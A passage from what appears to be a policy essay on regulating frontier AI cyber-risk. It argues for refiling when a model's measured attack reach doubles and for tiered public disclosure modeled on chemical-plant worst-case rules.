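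Models improve too quickly for a five-year update to be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but by December 2026 two newer models had solved it every time they completed a run. The NCSC advised organizations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The EPA's other trigger, a doubling or halving of the result, would work better. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the draft result rises from 390 networks to 1,090, which would require a new filing. Developers would need to file before using a model internally, because the Hugging Face incident involved a model still in testing.

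Disclosure creates a conflict similar to the one over chemical scenarios. The compromise in that case favors people who live or work near a plant, which doesn't carry over well to a frontier model because every organization with an internet connection is potentially within reach. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure. The public could see the assumptions, the result and the blank fields; security staff in exposed sectors could see which defenses had failed; and only the regulator would see how the attacks worked. The form above needs no description of an attack method, so a developer could publish it in full without giving an attacker instructions.
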